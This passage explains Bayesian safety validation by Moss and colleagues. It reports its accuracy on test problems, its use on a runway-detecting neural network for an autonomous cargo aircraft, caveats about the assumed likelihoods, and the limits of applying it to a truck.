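The first two tests favour likely inputs at first and gradually cover the unlikely ones. At the end, Moss and colleagues evaluate the statistical model on a grid of 250,000 inputs. The estimated failure probability is the share of the total likelihood that belongs to inputs for which the model predicts a failure.

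On three artificial problems with known answers, 999 tests gave estimates within 1 percent of the truth. On two of these problems, fitting the same model to random or evenly spread tests gave errors of 17 to 58 percent. On a problem with two separate failure regions, 90 tests combining all three kinds gave an error of 4 percent, while 90 boundary tests alone gave an error of 94 percent. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary tests without exploration tend to stay at one failure region, much as AST does.

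They then tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images from an autonomous cargo aircraft. Each simulated image had two parameters, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 tests because the method concentrated on difficult images. The estimated failure probability was only 0.0058, so direct sampling would have produced about six failures in the same number of tests. In 2023, Moss and colleagues were using the method to supplement the aircraft's FAA certification.

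They warn that the estimate depends heavily on the likelihoods they assumed, which they had not yet fitted to flight data. Their distribution for distance gives more weight to images close to the runway, where detection matters more, but every landing aircraft passes through all of these distances. The 0.0058 is therefore the chance of missing the runway in one image drawn with this weighting, not the chance that a landing goes wrong.

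The grid is practical because there are only two inputs. The truck's noise adds two numbers at every step, so a grid would be impossible. Testers could instead hold each error constant once it begins, and describe it by its size and start time. Bayesian safety validation could then estimate how often such errors cause a collision, but the estimate would leave out collisions caused by other patterns of error.
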